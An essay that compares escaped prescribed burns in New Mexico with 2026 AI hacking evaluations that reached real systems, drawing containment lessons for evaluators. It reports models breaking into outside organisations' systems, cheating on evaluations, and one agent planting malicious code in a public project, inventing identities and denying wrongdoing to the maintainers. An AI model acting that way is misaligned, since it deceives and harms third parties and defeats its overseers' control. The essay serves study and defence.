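# What escaped prescribed burns teach about containing dangerous AI capability tests

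## Prescribed burns and dangerous capability tests

A prescribed burn is a fire that people light on purpose, under a written plan, to clear fuel or restore land. In a dangerous capability test, people ask an AI model to do something harmful, such as break into a computer, to learn whether it can. In both practices, people deliberately create a limited danger because the alternative (a forest full of dry fuel, a model nobody has examined) looks worse, and the danger sometimes escapes. Fire agencies have to review their escapes and publish many of the reviews. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the British government's AI Security Institute each disclosed or confirmed that models under test had acted against real systems or people outside the test.

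### Why agencies burn

Many forests and grasslands need periodic fire. US federal, state, tribal and local agencies agree on common fire standards through the National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG). Its standard for prescribed burns (NWCG, 2022) blames fire exclusion, drought and invasive species, among other things, for leaving large areas in poor health and prone to severe wildfire. Burning some of the fuel on a day the agency chooses leaves less for a fire that starts in more dangerous conditions. NWCG also warns planners not to assume that inaction is safe.

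The Gallinas watershed, for example, supplies about 80 percent of the drinking water for Las Vegas, New Mexico, and the area around it, according to the US Forest Service's *Las Dispensas Rx Escape Narrative* (2022) ("Rx" means a prescribed burn). A 2006 decision proposed treating 8,170 acres of a 20,600-acre project area with machines, hand crews and fire to make a large crown fire, one that runs through the treetops, less likely in the watershed.

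Crews burn in two main ways. In a broadcast burn, the fire spreads across the ground of a whole unit. In a pile burn, crews stack the debris left by thinning and burn the heaps, often with snow on the ground. The ranger district that manages the Gallinas burns normally completes 400 to 600 acres a year of both kinds combined, according to the US Forest Service's *Gallinas Prescribed Fire Declared Wildfire Review* (2018).

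### The rulebook and the plan

Fire staff refer to the NWCG standard by its publication number, PMS 484. The current edition is from May 2022. Five federal agencies burn under it: the Forest Service, the Bureau of Land Management, the National Park Service, the Fish and Wildlife Service and the Bureau of Indian Affairs. Each agency may set stricter rules than the standard but not looser ones.

A companion form, the plan template PMS 484-1 from NWCG (2021), has 21 numbered elements. The author of a plan must address every one of them in order, marking any that do not apply. The finished plan is a legal document and the burn has to conform to it. If the crew wants to burn differently, somebody must amend the plan before ignition and get the amendment signed. The elements that bear most on containment are these:

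- Signatures, ignition authorisation and go/no-go checklist (elements 1 and 2): who approved the plan, between which dates the burn may start, and whether everything is in place on the day.
- Complexity rating (3): low, moderate or high, which determines how qualified the person running the burn must be.
- Description of the area (4), including the fuels just outside its boundary.
- Objectives and prescription (5 and 7): what the fire should achieve, and the range of weather, fuel and fire-behaviour conditions within which crews may light it.
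- Organisation and equipment (11): the minimum crew for each phase.
- Test fire, ignition plan and holding plan (14 to 16).
- Contingency plan (17): the trigger points that require action, the further crews and equipment, and the longest they may take to arrive.
- Wildfire declaration (18): who may declare, and what happens then.
- Monitoring and post-burn activities (20 and 21).

The other elements cover matters such as money, scheduling, forecasts, briefings, radio channels, medical emergencies and smoke.

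NWCG divides responsibility for a prescribed burn among several people. A plan preparer writes the plan, and a technical reviewer, who must be someone else, checks it. Both must have qualified to run burns at least as complex as the one planned. The agency administrator, a line manager such as a district ranger, forest supervisor or park superintendent, approves the plan and authorises ignition. The burn boss carries out the plan and answers to the administrator or the local fire management organisation. On a larger burn, a firing boss directs the people lighting the fire, another supervisor directs the holding resources (the crews and equipment that keep the fire inside its lines), and a fire effects monitor records weather and fire behaviour. On a small burn, the burn boss may also direct the holding resources.

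### From approval to the last ember

The plan comes after an environmental analysis, which must cover the whole project area. Even after the plan is reviewed and signed, the crew may not light anything until the administrator also signs an ignition authorisation, which is valid only between two dates. NWCG does not intend administrators to sign both documents at the same sitting. Months can pass between a plan and a burn, so before authorising ignition the administrator should discuss with the burn boss or the fire manager what has changed, such as a drought or new houses near the unit.

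On the day of the burn, the burn boss gets a local forecast, briefs everyone and completes the go/no-go checklist. If any answer is "no", the crew may not light anything, including the test fire.

Crews first light a small test fire to see how the unit will burn. NWCG wants it in a spot that is representative of the unit and easy to control, but those two requirements can conflict. Crews have chosen cooler or damper spots, or lit early in the morning, and then underestimated the afternoon fire. After watching the test fire, the burn boss records a judgement on whether the burn can go ahead according to the plan and meet its objective.

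If the decision is to go ahead, the crew lights the fire by hand with drip torches or from the air. The firing boss adjusts the pattern and pace as the fire responds to slope, fuel and wind. Meanwhile, holding crews work along the control line (the road, stream or cleared strip that bounds the unit) and look for spot fires, which start when wind carries embers across the line. Contingency resources are kept on site or within a set travel time, and the burn boss has to check that they remain available in every phase. If they drop below the minimum in the plan, the crew must secure the burn until replacements are found.

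The last steps are mop-up, which means putting out the remaining heat, and patrol, which means checking the area until the fire is out. This work is slow and easy to underrate. NWCG notes that a significant number of burns are declared wildfires at this stage, when most people have gone home. The burn boss stays responsible until the fire is officially out, or until another qualified burn boss or the local fire organisation formally takes over.

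### When a burn becomes a wildfire

An ember across the line does not by itself make a burn a wildfire. If the contingency resources catch the spot fire and bring the burn back within its plan, the burn may continue. NWCG requires a declaration when at least one of two conditions holds:

- Conditions have gone beyond the prescription, and the holding crews, even with the contingency resources, will not be able to make the fire secure before the next burning period (the part of the day when fires spread fastest) is over.
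- The fire has left the project area or probably will, contingency actions have failed or probably will, and crews cannot contain the fire by the end of the next burning period.

Both conditions depend on a forecast as well as what has already happened. A burn boss who can see that the reserves will not be enough has to act before they fail. The burn boss and the administrator can also agree to declare a wildfire for other reasons.

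The plan names in advance who has the authority to declare, who then takes command, whom to notify and what the crews do next. A declaration requires a formal review. The review must compare the plan with agency policy and the crew's actions with the plan, and it must examine the qualifications of the key people, including the administrator who approved the plan.

### Testing whether a model can hack

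The AI incidents of 2026 arose mostly from tests of hacking ability. A common form of these tests is the capture-the-flag exercise, which human security specialists also use for training. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes one. The evaluator gives the model a fictional scenario, such as a job at an invented company, and tells it that a piece of secret information, the flag, is hidden on another machine on the network. The model's task is to break in and retrieve it. The evaluator doesn't prescribe a method, because one aim is to learn which methods the model can find.

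The model works as an agent. It issues a command, reads the result and issues the next, usually with no person in between. One attempt at one task is called a run. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that the runs in which Claude models reached real systems lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work. Anthropic's first search for escapes covered 141,006 runs, far more than any team could watch as closely as a burn boss watches a fire.

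Some tests use a network of machines rather than a single target. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates advanced models, uses simulated networks called cyber ranges. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine comparison of an old range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs.

Developers run these tests before release because the results are supposed to determine how they release the model and with what protections. A company cannot tell how strong a filter it needs without knowing whether its model can break into a corporate network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the same reason for running the tests from which the company's agents escaped.

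Evaluators switch safeguards off to measure what the underlying model can do. A commercial model usually comes with classifiers, which are separate filters that detect and block dangerous requests or actions. If a model fails a hacking task with the filters on, evaluators may not know whether it lacked the ability or the filters stopped it. Filters can also fail, and determined users look for ways round them. In its first notice of the July incident, OpenAI (2026) described the aim as estimating maximal cyber capabilities. AISI wants its test conditions to match what a capable human attacker would have, including access to the open internet.

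Tests vary in how many safeguards they remove. Anthropic's models ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring for misuse, but kept their built-in safety training. OpenAI also reduced its models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks. AISI, as a trusted tester, tested models with the developers' classifiers disabled.

This is a sound way to measure capability, and the same information would be hard to get otherwise. But it removes a barrier when the evaluator knows least about the model, and containment then depends entirely on the barriers that remain. Anthropic concedes that the practice is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". It later checked the classifiers on one of its public models, Claude Fable 5, against the three incidents it had studied most closely, and found that they would have blocked all three. These tests also differ from prescribed burns because an evaluator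 measuring maximum capability sets no upper limit, while a burn boss wants a fire hot enough to do the job and no hotter.

### Sandbox and scope

The main remaining barrier is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent from reaching anything outside it. OpenAI's sandboxes are virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model requests, while restricting what code can run and whether it can affect the outside world. Few sandboxes are completely sealed. Agents often need to install software, so evaluators leave them some route to it and must guard each route. AISI's sandbox separated the agents from the institute's other systems, but AISI deliberately gave them access to the open internet.

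A test's scope defines which systems and people the agent may interact with, and which actions it may take. A sandbox limits what the agent is able to reach, so an evaluator can have one without the other. Anthropic found that none of the prompts in its four incidents stated which systems were in scope. They incorrectly stated that there was no internet access. AISI had not specifically instructed its agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

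The distinction affects what counts as an escape. AISI stresses that its agents never broke out of their sandbox. A spokesperson for Irregular, a security firm that builds and runs tests for several developers, likewise denied that there had been any "sandbox escape" when a model from Meta entered another company's systems, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Both statements can be true even if an outsider has to deal with an intrusion. Here, "test escape" therefore means any run whose actions reach real systems or people outside the scope, whether or not a barrier was broken. If nobody wrote down a scope, strangers and their systems count as outside it.

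### The fires and the test escapes

The three fires below all began on one ranger district of the Santa Fe National Forest. The earliest started with piles lit in October 2017, and the news site Wildfire Today treats a 2022 burn, Las Dispensas, as a continuation of the same multi-unit project. The Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center's *Gallinas Las Dispensas Prescribed Fire Declared Wildfire Review 2022* (2022) outlines that burn, and its *Gallinas Canyon Pile Prescribed Burn Declared Wildfire Review 2022* (2022) outlines a pile burn from the same winter. The two resulting wildfires merged into what was then the largest in New Mexico's history. It burned more than 341,000 acres and 903 structures, according to Wildfire Today's *US Forest Service to resume prescribed fires* (2022).

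Irregular appears repeatedly among the test escapes, just as the district does among the fires. It built the environments for Anthropic's four incidents and ran the test in which Google's Gemini models entered three companies' systems. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, attributes the Gemini incident to human error.

| Date | In charge | What got out | Source |
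|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 to January 2018 | US Forest Service, Santa Fe National Forest | Fire spread from burning piles over three months | Wildfire Today |
| January to April 2022 | US Forest Service, same district | Piles lit in January became the Calf Canyon Fire in April | Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center |
| 6 April 2022 | US Forest Service, same district | The Las Dispensas burn became the Hermits Peak Fire | Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center |
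| January 2026 | Anthropic, with Irregular | An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems | Anthropic |
| From April 2026 | Anthropic, with Irregular | Three Claude models entered three organisations' systems | Anthropic |
| May 2026 | Irregular, for Google | Gemini models entered three companies' systems | Kerns |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Agents left isolation and entered the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform | OpenAI |
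| 25 to 28 July 2026 | AISI | Agents in 10 runs took 19 actions beyond the test's limits | AISI |
| Reported August 2026 | Irregular, for Meta | A Meta model exploited a flaw in an outside service | The Star |

Everyone in the second column deliberately created the danger that escaped, though none of them meant to harm an outsider. How should someone who creates a danger on purpose plan for it, stop it and take responsibility for it?

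## Setting the conditions under which a burn or test may start

The prescription, element 7 of a burn plan, is a table of limits on conditions such as wind, humidity and fuel moisture. Most rows have two limits. A fire burning past the cool, damp limit will go out or leave most of the fuel unburned, and one burning past the hot, dry limit may kill trees that the agency wants to keep or cross the control line. The crew may burn only while every condition is within its limits.

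### How planners choose the limits

Planners start with the fire they want and work back to the weather that would produce it. The U.S. Forest Service's *Gallinas-Las Dispensas Prescribed Fire Declared Wildfire Review* (2022) reproduces the prescription the crew used at Las Dispensas on 6 April 2022. The planners wanted to kill no more than 20 percent of the trees over 12 inches in diameter and, according to the burn file the Forest Service released, to remove about 60 percent of the fuel. So the fire had to be hot enough to consume dead branches and logs, with flames short enough to spare the big trees.

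The planners set the mild and severe ends of the prescription with BehavePlus, a program that predicts fire behaviour from fuel, weather and slope. One of its modules calculates the speed and flame length of a fire on the ground. Others estimate how far embers will travel, how easily they will start new fires and how high the heat will scorch the trees.

They had to describe the vegetation to the program by choosing fuel models, which are standard profiles of grass, shrubs, fallen needles or logging debris. They chose three for needles, leaves and dead wood under trees, and one for light logging debris. Everything the program calculates depends on that choice. In the same wind, a grass model can give much longer flames and a much faster fire than a model of fallen needles.

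Fuel moisture takes up several rows because thin fuel dries faster than thick fuel. Fire staff classify dead fuel by roughly how long it takes to adjust to a change in the air: one hour for needles and grass, 10 hours for twigs, 100 for branches and 1,000 for logs. To measure moisture, they weigh a sample, dry it in an oven and weigh it again. On 3 April 2022, district staff collected a sample of 10-hour fuel at Las Dispensas that weighed 27.1 grams before drying and 24.5 grams after. Its moisture was 11 percent, which is the 2.6 grams of lost water divided by the dry weight. Live needles can exceed 100 percent because they can hold more water than dry matter.

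These were the plan's main limits for a broadcast burn, next to the forecast and the readings for 6 April:

| Condition | Cool, damp limit | Hot, dry limit | Forecast or reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 30°F | 80°F | Forecast 54 to 58°F |
| Relative humidity | 60% | 12% | Forecast minimum 9 to 13%; 10% during the burn |
| Wind 20 feet up | 0 mph | 25 mph | Forecast 10 to 15 mph, gusts to 25 |
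| Wind at flame height | 0 mph | 8 mph | 8 mph during the burn |
| 1-hour fuel moisture | 12% | 5% | 8% on 3 April; 4% during the burn |
| 10-hour fuel moisture | 13% | 6% | 11% on 3 April |
| 100-hour fuel moisture | 14% | 7% | 16% on 3 April |
| 1,000-hour fuel moisture | none | 15% | 16% on 3 April |

Wind has two rows because forecasts give its speed at a standard height, while the fire responds to the wind at the flames. The burn boss multiplied the forecast speed of 10 to 15 mph by 0.3 to allow for shelter from the trees, which gave about 3 to 4.5 mph. The same calculation reduced the forecast gusts to 7.5 mph, just under the limit of 8.

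A table like this limits each condition separately, so the prescription can permit the hottest, driest and windiest allowed conditions all at once. The risk assessment for the Gallinas plan stated that crews would burn only when they could expect low to moderate fire behaviour, but the review team found that the prescription also allowed weather that would produce high-end fire behaviour.

On the day of the burn, the burn boss compares the table with a spot forecast, which the National Weather Service writes on request for a specific site. A forecast for a whole zone may be of little use for one canyon. The burn boss at Las Dispensas requested a spot forecast at 8:23 in the morning and had it by 9:38. It predicted a minimum humidity of 9 to 13 percent for the day, and the plan required at least 12. Most of the forecast range was therefore outside the prescription before the burn started.

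The requests for these forecasts also had wrong dates and gave the area as 1,204 acres, the whole project, when the crew intended to burn about 150. Several staff told the reviewers that forecasts for the site seldom matched what they saw there, because the terrain steered the wind. Yet the choice of where to burn that day depended on the forecast wind direction.

### A forest that no longer matched the plan

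The agency administrator approved the December 2019 plan for Las Dispensas in January 2020 and again in October 2021. The plan relied on a 2006 environmental analysis that nobody had revisited in 16 years. Staff began an addendum in 2019 but never finished it.

The fuel had changed in the meantime. Thinning in 2008 had opened the canopy and let grass grow. Vegetation maps made from 2014 data already assigned much of the unit a fuel model for grass beneath open trees, but the planners did not use it. The summer rains of 2021 brought more grass, which dried in the autumn and stayed upright because too little snow fell to flatten it.

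In June and July 2021, contractors prepared the control lines by thinning the trees, dragging the debris at least 66 feet into the unit and scattering it up to two feet deep. That left only needles, twigs and patches of grass next to the line, which should have made the line easier to hold. But it also concentrated heavy debris inside the unit, some of it under trees whose lower branches could carry fire into the crowns. The U.S. Forest Service reviewers thought a fuel model for heavier logging debris would have described the thinned areas better. Three months after the contractors finished, the administrator approved the plan again with its original fuel models.

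In a separate error, the planners underestimated the crew needed to contain an escaped fire. They expected the fire to spread at 22.8 chains an hour (a chain is 66 feet) and asked for crews that could build control line faster than that. But crews have to build line along both sides of an escape. Under the risk assessment, the planners should have calculated the required rate with a BehavePlus module, but they didn't run it. The module gives a rate of at least 48 chains an hour under the most optimistic assumptions, more than twice the planners' figure.

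The risk assessment also gave the chance of embers igniting fuel outside the unit as low in one place and moderate to high in another. On the afternoon of the burn, the lookout put that chance at 70 percent. The assessment lowered several risk ratings from high to moderate because of safeguards that were weaker than assumed or, in one case, never listed. The administrator therefore approved a plan that only appeared to have reduced its risks.

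### Drier than anyone recognised

The district had turned down several chances to burn in unsuitable conditions. It called off burning in November 2021 because of 35 mph winds. In March 2022 it cancelled again after snowstorms, and samples taken on 16 March showed that the fuel was too wet. That damp spell made it easier to overlook the drought.

The official drought rating for the area had improved only from "exceptional" to "extreme". The winter's snow came late and melted early. When more snow fell on the weekend before the burn, staff treated it as offsetting the long-term drought. The branches and logs sampled on 3 April were fairly damp, which seemed to support this view. But needles and grass carry a fire across the ground, and they can dry within hours. Hot, dry and windy conditions peaked on 5 April, and the cold front that followed brought even drier air. The burn boss noted in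 the escape narrative that the morning of the burn felt chilly.

Live trees were also drying. Between 16 March and 3 April, the moisture in the needles of four conifer species fell by an average of 19 percentage points, to 94 percent. When fire modellers have no measurements, they usually assume 100 percent to predict whether a ground fire will climb into the crowns. The plan required staff to sample the needles, and they did, but the prescription set no limit for the result, so the crew had no rule for responding to this warning sign.

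They also lacked a record of the season's weather. The automatic weather station that best represented the site was out of service because nobody had maintained it. The next nearest station was on the other side of a major ridge and had been offline for several weeks that winter.

### The test fire and the afternoon

The burn boss chose Unit 10, one of ten subdivisions of Las Dispensas, because most of it had burned before and its surface fuel seemed light. The forecast northwest wind would also push the fire away from private land. Instead, the wind came mostly from the south and east, though the burn boss noted a few minutes of northwest wind around 13:00 and another shift to the north or northwest later in the afternoon.

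The crew lit the test fire at 11:34, in needles two inches deep on top of a rocky knob. They chose the spot because it had little heavy fuel and they could easily put the fire out there. The fire took time to react. Where heavier debris lay under a tree, though, the whole tree went up in flames. The burn boss judged the test successful and reported this to dispatch at 12:34. (The unit log in the burn file has the fire lit at 11:47 and the judgement at 12:20.)

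The crew brought the fire downslope from the knob into the debris the contractors had left. The plan required the test fire to represent the unit, and the reviewers concluded that it had not. The burning trees were the most useful result of the test because they showed what would happen wherever debris lay under branches, and there was far more debris further down the slope.

The humidity readings gave false comfort too. A lookout took them with a handheld meter on the shaded side of a ridge half a mile or so away. The reviewers later recalculated them from the temperatures that the lookout had also recorded:

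| Time | Humidity as recorded | Humidity as recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 25% | 24% |
| 13:00 | 22% | 11% |
| 14:00 | 23% | 23% |
| 15:00 | 18% | 13% |
| 16:00 | 10% | 6% |

If the recalculated figures are right, humidity was already below the 12 percent limit at 13:00, less than half an hour after the burn boss reported that the test had succeeded. It recovered for a time and then fell much further. The plan called for readings every half hour once humidity came close to 12 percent, but the lookout kept taking them hourly.

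The first small spot fire appeared at 13:35. Another at 14:26 grew to a quarter of an acre before crews contained it. They paused ignition, resumed at about 15:45 and stopped for good about ten minutes later, when several spot fires appeared across the line. By 16:06 the burn boss had counted about a dozen. At 16:30 the fire ran uphill through the treetops. The administrator declared a wildfire within the next 15 minutes, about four hours after the test fire was judged a success. The escaped burn, named the Hermits Peak Fire, became part of the merged fire of more than 341,000 acres.

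### Pressure and doubts

The district was trying to catch up. A government shutdown had stopped work in the winter of 2018–19. A court injunction to protect the Mexican spotted owl restricted burning from September 2019 to October 2020, and the pandemic sent most employees home starting in March 2020. Congress had also given the Forest Service $3 billion to restore land and reduce wildfire risk. The agency expected to burn between 2.5 and 4 million acres a year, up from an average of 1.4 million.

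The U.S. Forest Service reviewers wrote that forest and district staff and the burn boss all unrealistically expected to begin catching up after two years of delays. District fire employees felt pressure to "accomplish the mission". Then, in early April, there was a short period when a crew was available, the smoke would disperse and the forecast seemed acceptable.

The pressure seems to have affected the decision to start more than the pace of the work. During the afternoon the supervisors agreed to be patient with ignition and did not expect to finish the unit that day. But a crew can light a fire slowly and carefully and still be wrong to burn that hillside.

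On 5 April, the day before the burn, members of the holding crew discussed whether the debris along the lines was too dense. Both before ignition and after the burn boss accepted the test fire, some personnel thought the dry conditions would make the burn difficult and raise the risk, but they accepted the assignment. Residents had also raised concerns about the drought and the wind when the district phoned and emailed them about the burn. The plan set limits for humidity and wind, but none of these concerns was tied to a number that could have stopped the burn.

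### What it means to follow the plan

The review team concluded that the crew followed the approved plan. Forest Service chief Randy Moore, who had paused the agency's burning nationwide that May, repeated the finding in a foreword. The team also found every element of the plan consistent with agency policy, but marked six as having contributed to the escape: the complexity rating, the description of the area, the prescription, the crew organisation, the holding plan and the contingency plan.

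On the day the review came out, Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham asked how the Forest Service could repeatedly approve a plan several years old without adjusting it for drought (Office of the Governor of New Mexico, *Governor condemns missteps identified by Forest Service review of prescribed burn*, 2022). She also objected that the burn had gone ahead "without any immediate data for weather conditions" and that nobody seemed to have been held to account for the mistakes.

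The crew had a spot forecast from that morning and took readings throughout the day, so the complaint about weather data is overstated, though they lacked a good nearby weather station and a reliable way of measuring humidity. The governor was right about the plan's age. Whoever approved it in October 2021 should have noticed the debris that contractors had left in July, but did not.

The finding that the crew followed the plan is also generous. The plan required a representative test fire, a minimum humidity of 12 percent and more frequent readings near that limit, and the review documents a failure on each. The reviewers gave weight to the crew's belief that conditions were within the prescription. That is a reasonable basis for judging whether individuals acted in good faith, but a poor one for judging whether the system works, because the crew's false belief was a large part of what went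 wrong.

Agency policy made the problem hard to notice because it did not require the module that would have shown the crew was too small, or the mapping tools that would have shown the grass. The reviewers also observed that training focused on complying with policy when writing and carrying out a plan. Someone could therefore follow policy fully and still have a plan that described the forest incorrectly. Among other changes, the reviewers asked the agency to define what an annual "review" of a plan involves, including whether anyone must visit the site to look at the fuel.

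### What can change before an AI test

The danger of an AI test, like that of a burn, depends on conditions that can change between planning and starting. The most important for an AI test are how capable the model is, whether it can solve the task in the way the evaluator intended, and what it can reach over the network. AISI had trouble with all three in July 2026.

AISI's comparison of two cyber ranges had 122 runs, of which 43 used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 44 used five other models. AISI reported that agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions outside the limits of the test between 25 and 28 July. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of those actions, both in one run. Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

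Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. AISI writes in its technical report that the agent searched the internet for material related to the task and picked a public software project, apparently mistaking it for part of the test. The agent tried to insert malicious code into the project, invented people to vouch for the code, and wrote to the real maintainers under false names. When a member of the public warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used a second invented identity to support the denial. It also left messages and accounts that agents in later runs found and used.

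The attempt failed because a human maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects. For example, the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment where the suspicious member of the public was examining its code. AISI also acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

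On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began examining the agent's activity within minutes. They declared a security incident, stopped all related tests and cut off internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. They responded quickly to the alert, but the agents had begun acting against real people and organisations three days earlier, on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no real-time monitoring of the runs.

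### The judgment that AISI did not revisit

AISI had given the agents internet access partly so they could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models. AISI concedes in its incident report that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

This is close to what happened with the Gallinas plan. In both cases, people made a judgment that may have been sound at the time, and others kept relying on it after conditions had changed. Neither organisation had a rule that made such judgments expire.

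AISI could have restricted network access in this evaluation, since it already used detailed network controls in all its others. But open access was the default for cyber tests, so nobody had to argue for it each time. AISI points out that such settings were common practice among evaluators. They were in mid-2026, but this is the same kind of defence as saying that a burn plan met agency policy. The software developer Simon Willison was less surprised than AISI, and wrote in a note on the technical report that attacks on real targets were to be expected from agents with an open network and no classifiers.

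AISI also had recent evidence that the conditions were changing. In spring 2026, it reported that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up. On 21 July, it reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The first of the unsanctioned actions came four days later, which left little time to redesign the testing programme. Cheating on a test is also very different from deceiving strangers, but the finding undermined the assumption behind the July test that models with safety training would stay within limits nobody had spelled out. As with the drying needles at Las Dispensas, staff had measured something relevant, but no rule connected the measurement to the decision about whether to start.

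The second condition, that the agent can solve the task as intended, is the easiest to check. In some of the July runs, AISI had set up the prompt wrongly, and the agent concluded that no solution existed within the test. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more creative and transgressive methods. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed. Still, an evaluator can confirm with little effort that the intended route works before starting the test, and AISI is adding checks for this.

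Capability is harder to handle than weather. A burn boss can wait for a better day, since humidity falls in the afternoon and usually recovers at night, but an evaluator who waits will get a more capable model. In that respect capability is more like fuel building up in an unburned forest, and a judgment that the risk is acceptable becomes less reliable with every release. The evaluator also cannot cap capability, because that is what the test measures.

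The limits therefore have to be on the other conditions, and they should tighten as models improve. An evaluator might allow open internet access for a model that cannot yet carry out a long attack, and require a closed or filtered network for any stronger or untested model. The judgment should expire when a new model arrives, because a yearly review would be too slow when the relevant ability doubles every few months. Signing it again would achieve little unless someone also checked whether the facts behind it still held. The district failed to make that check in October 2021.

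### Could a test fire have helped?

Crews light a test fire because a forecast can be wrong. An evaluator could likewise begin with a few trial runs and read the transcripts closely before starting the rest. At the rates AISI observed, a small trial would often have missed the problem. If each Mythos 5 run had a 9 in 43 chance of going out of bounds, the chance of seeing no problem would have been about 31 percent in five trial runs and about 10 percent in ten. For GPT-5.6 Sol, at a rate of 1 in 35, it would have been about 75 percent in ten trial runs. These figures assume independent runs, but the runs were not entirely independent, since some agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

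Trial runs pose the same conflict that the crew faced on the knob. A trial on a closed network is easy to contain, but it doesn't show what an agent will do with the open internet. Running the trial on the open internet would show this, but it would also expose strangers to the risk the trial is meant to detect.

Simulation offers a way round this. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built simulated copies of AISI's original evaluation and ran the model in them. Mythos 5 frequently attacked there too, and the researchers found similar results in models from other developers. So a simulated internet can reveal the behaviour without endangering anyone. But the researchers knew from the incident what sort of attack to look for and could build the simulation around it, whereas an evaluator working beforehand would have had to guess.

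Their other findings suggest that evaluators should not count on the model to recognise the limits. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A clearer instruction about scope might still help, but given these results it is a weak substitute for a network that blocks the action. AISI (2026) likewise concluded in October that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

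AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most evaluation work could resume, with tighter network controls and live monitoring of runs. Three days earlier, AISI had reported that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out similar unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's previous models did, so a judgment based on GPT-5.6 Sol's single bad run in July would already have been out of date.

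## The go/no-go checklist and who signs it

Two people have to approve each burn. The agency administrator signs the ignition authorisation in advance, and the burn boss signs the go/no-go checklist on the day.

### The questions

The checklist in the NWCG template starts with two preliminary questions. First, the burn boss must say whether conditions in or next to the unit, such as drought or the amount of fuel, have changed in ways the planners did not consider when they wrote the prescription. This is the only question on the form where "yes" is the worrying answer. If the answer is "no", the burn boss goes straight to the main checklist. After a "yes", the burn boss must confirm that someone has either reviewed the plan and approved an amendment or determined that it needs none. Without that confirmation, the crew may not burn.

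That second option leaves a lot to judgment, because NWCG does not state on the form who may decide that a plan needs no amendment, or on what evidence. Oregon State University Extension's *Prescribed Fire Go/No-Go Checklist* (2022), a draft version for Oregon, is stricter. The burn boss must confirm that all site conditions match those in the plan, and a "no" stops the burn.

The main checklist has nine questions:

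1. Does the crew have every permit and clearance?
2. Has the agency notified everyone it has to notify?
3. Has the crew completed or addressed the preparation in the plan, and has someone checked it?
4. Has the burn boss obtained the required current and projected forecasts, and are they favourable?
5. Are conditions within every limit of the prescription?
6. Does the burn meet every smoke requirement?
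7. Are all the planned people and equipment on site, available and working?
8. Has someone checked that the contingency resources for that day's burning are available?
9. Has everyone had a briefing on the objectives, their own assignment, the hazards, the escape routes and the safety zones?

If all nine answers are "yes", the crew may light the test fire. The burn boss then answers one more question, which begins "in your judgment", about whether the crew can carry out the burn according to the plan and whether it will meet the objective. The burn boss may use this judgment to stop a burn that passed all nine questions, but not to go ahead with one that failed any of them.

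The form has improved over the years. In the NWCG (2002) edition, the burn boss gave this opinion before the test fire, so the opinion could not reflect how the unit burned. That edition also had no preliminary questions about changed conditions.

The burn boss must complete a new checklist for each day of ignition and is the only person required to sign it, though agencies may add questions and signatures. NWCG advises burn bosses to hear from the people in charge of holding, ignition and safety before deciding, because people who know a site well can fail to notice that it has changed. These conversations are meant to bring out doubts like those some of the holding crew at Las Dispensas had about the debris the day before the burn. But the advice is a lesson learned and is not binding.

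### The administrator's authorisation

NWCG recommends, but does not require, that the administrator discuss eight matters with the burn boss or the local fire manager before signing. Some, such as permits, notifications and what has changed since the plan was approved, overlap with the checklist. Others concern what might happen after signing, including whether other fires could take crews away, when the administrator wants to be told that the crew is using its contingency plan, and what the administrator expects about declaring a wildfire.

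NWCG also sets no maximum length for the authorisation. The administrator, the fire manager and the burn boss negotiate the period, and the crew can burn within it even if the administrator is away. If nobody has lit the fire by the end date, the administrator must sign again. If someone amends the plan in the meantime, the administrator must review the authorisation and confirm it is still valid.

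Signing for a period of several weeks is convenient because good burning weather can arrive at short notice, but it means the administrator approves days for which no useful forecast exists yet. The form includes the administrator's expectation of a briefing if conditions change, but the burn boss has to notice the change and decide that it matters.

### The 2022 pause

On 20 May 2022, about six weeks after the Las Dispensas burn escaped, Forest Service chief Randy Moore stopped all prescribed burning on national forests for 90 days and ordered a review of the programme. The Forest Service's parent department published the results in September (USDA 2022). The review team, which included state foresters as well as Forest Service managers, went through reports on escapes from the previous 20 years or more.

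Many of the causes the team listed also appear in the account of Las Dispensas: wrong descriptions of fuel, too little attention to drought, unrepresentative test fires and pressure to get the work done. The team also found that administrators, who were ultimately responsible for the fire, tended to leave managing risk to the people on the ground. The team wrote that the agency had "a single point of success or failure: the burn boss".

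Moore allowed burning to resume on condition that every unit adopted seven changes. Most of them bring the administrator closer to the burn:

- Staff have to check every plan, including plans for burning piles, against current conditions before using it, and the administrator has to certify the result.
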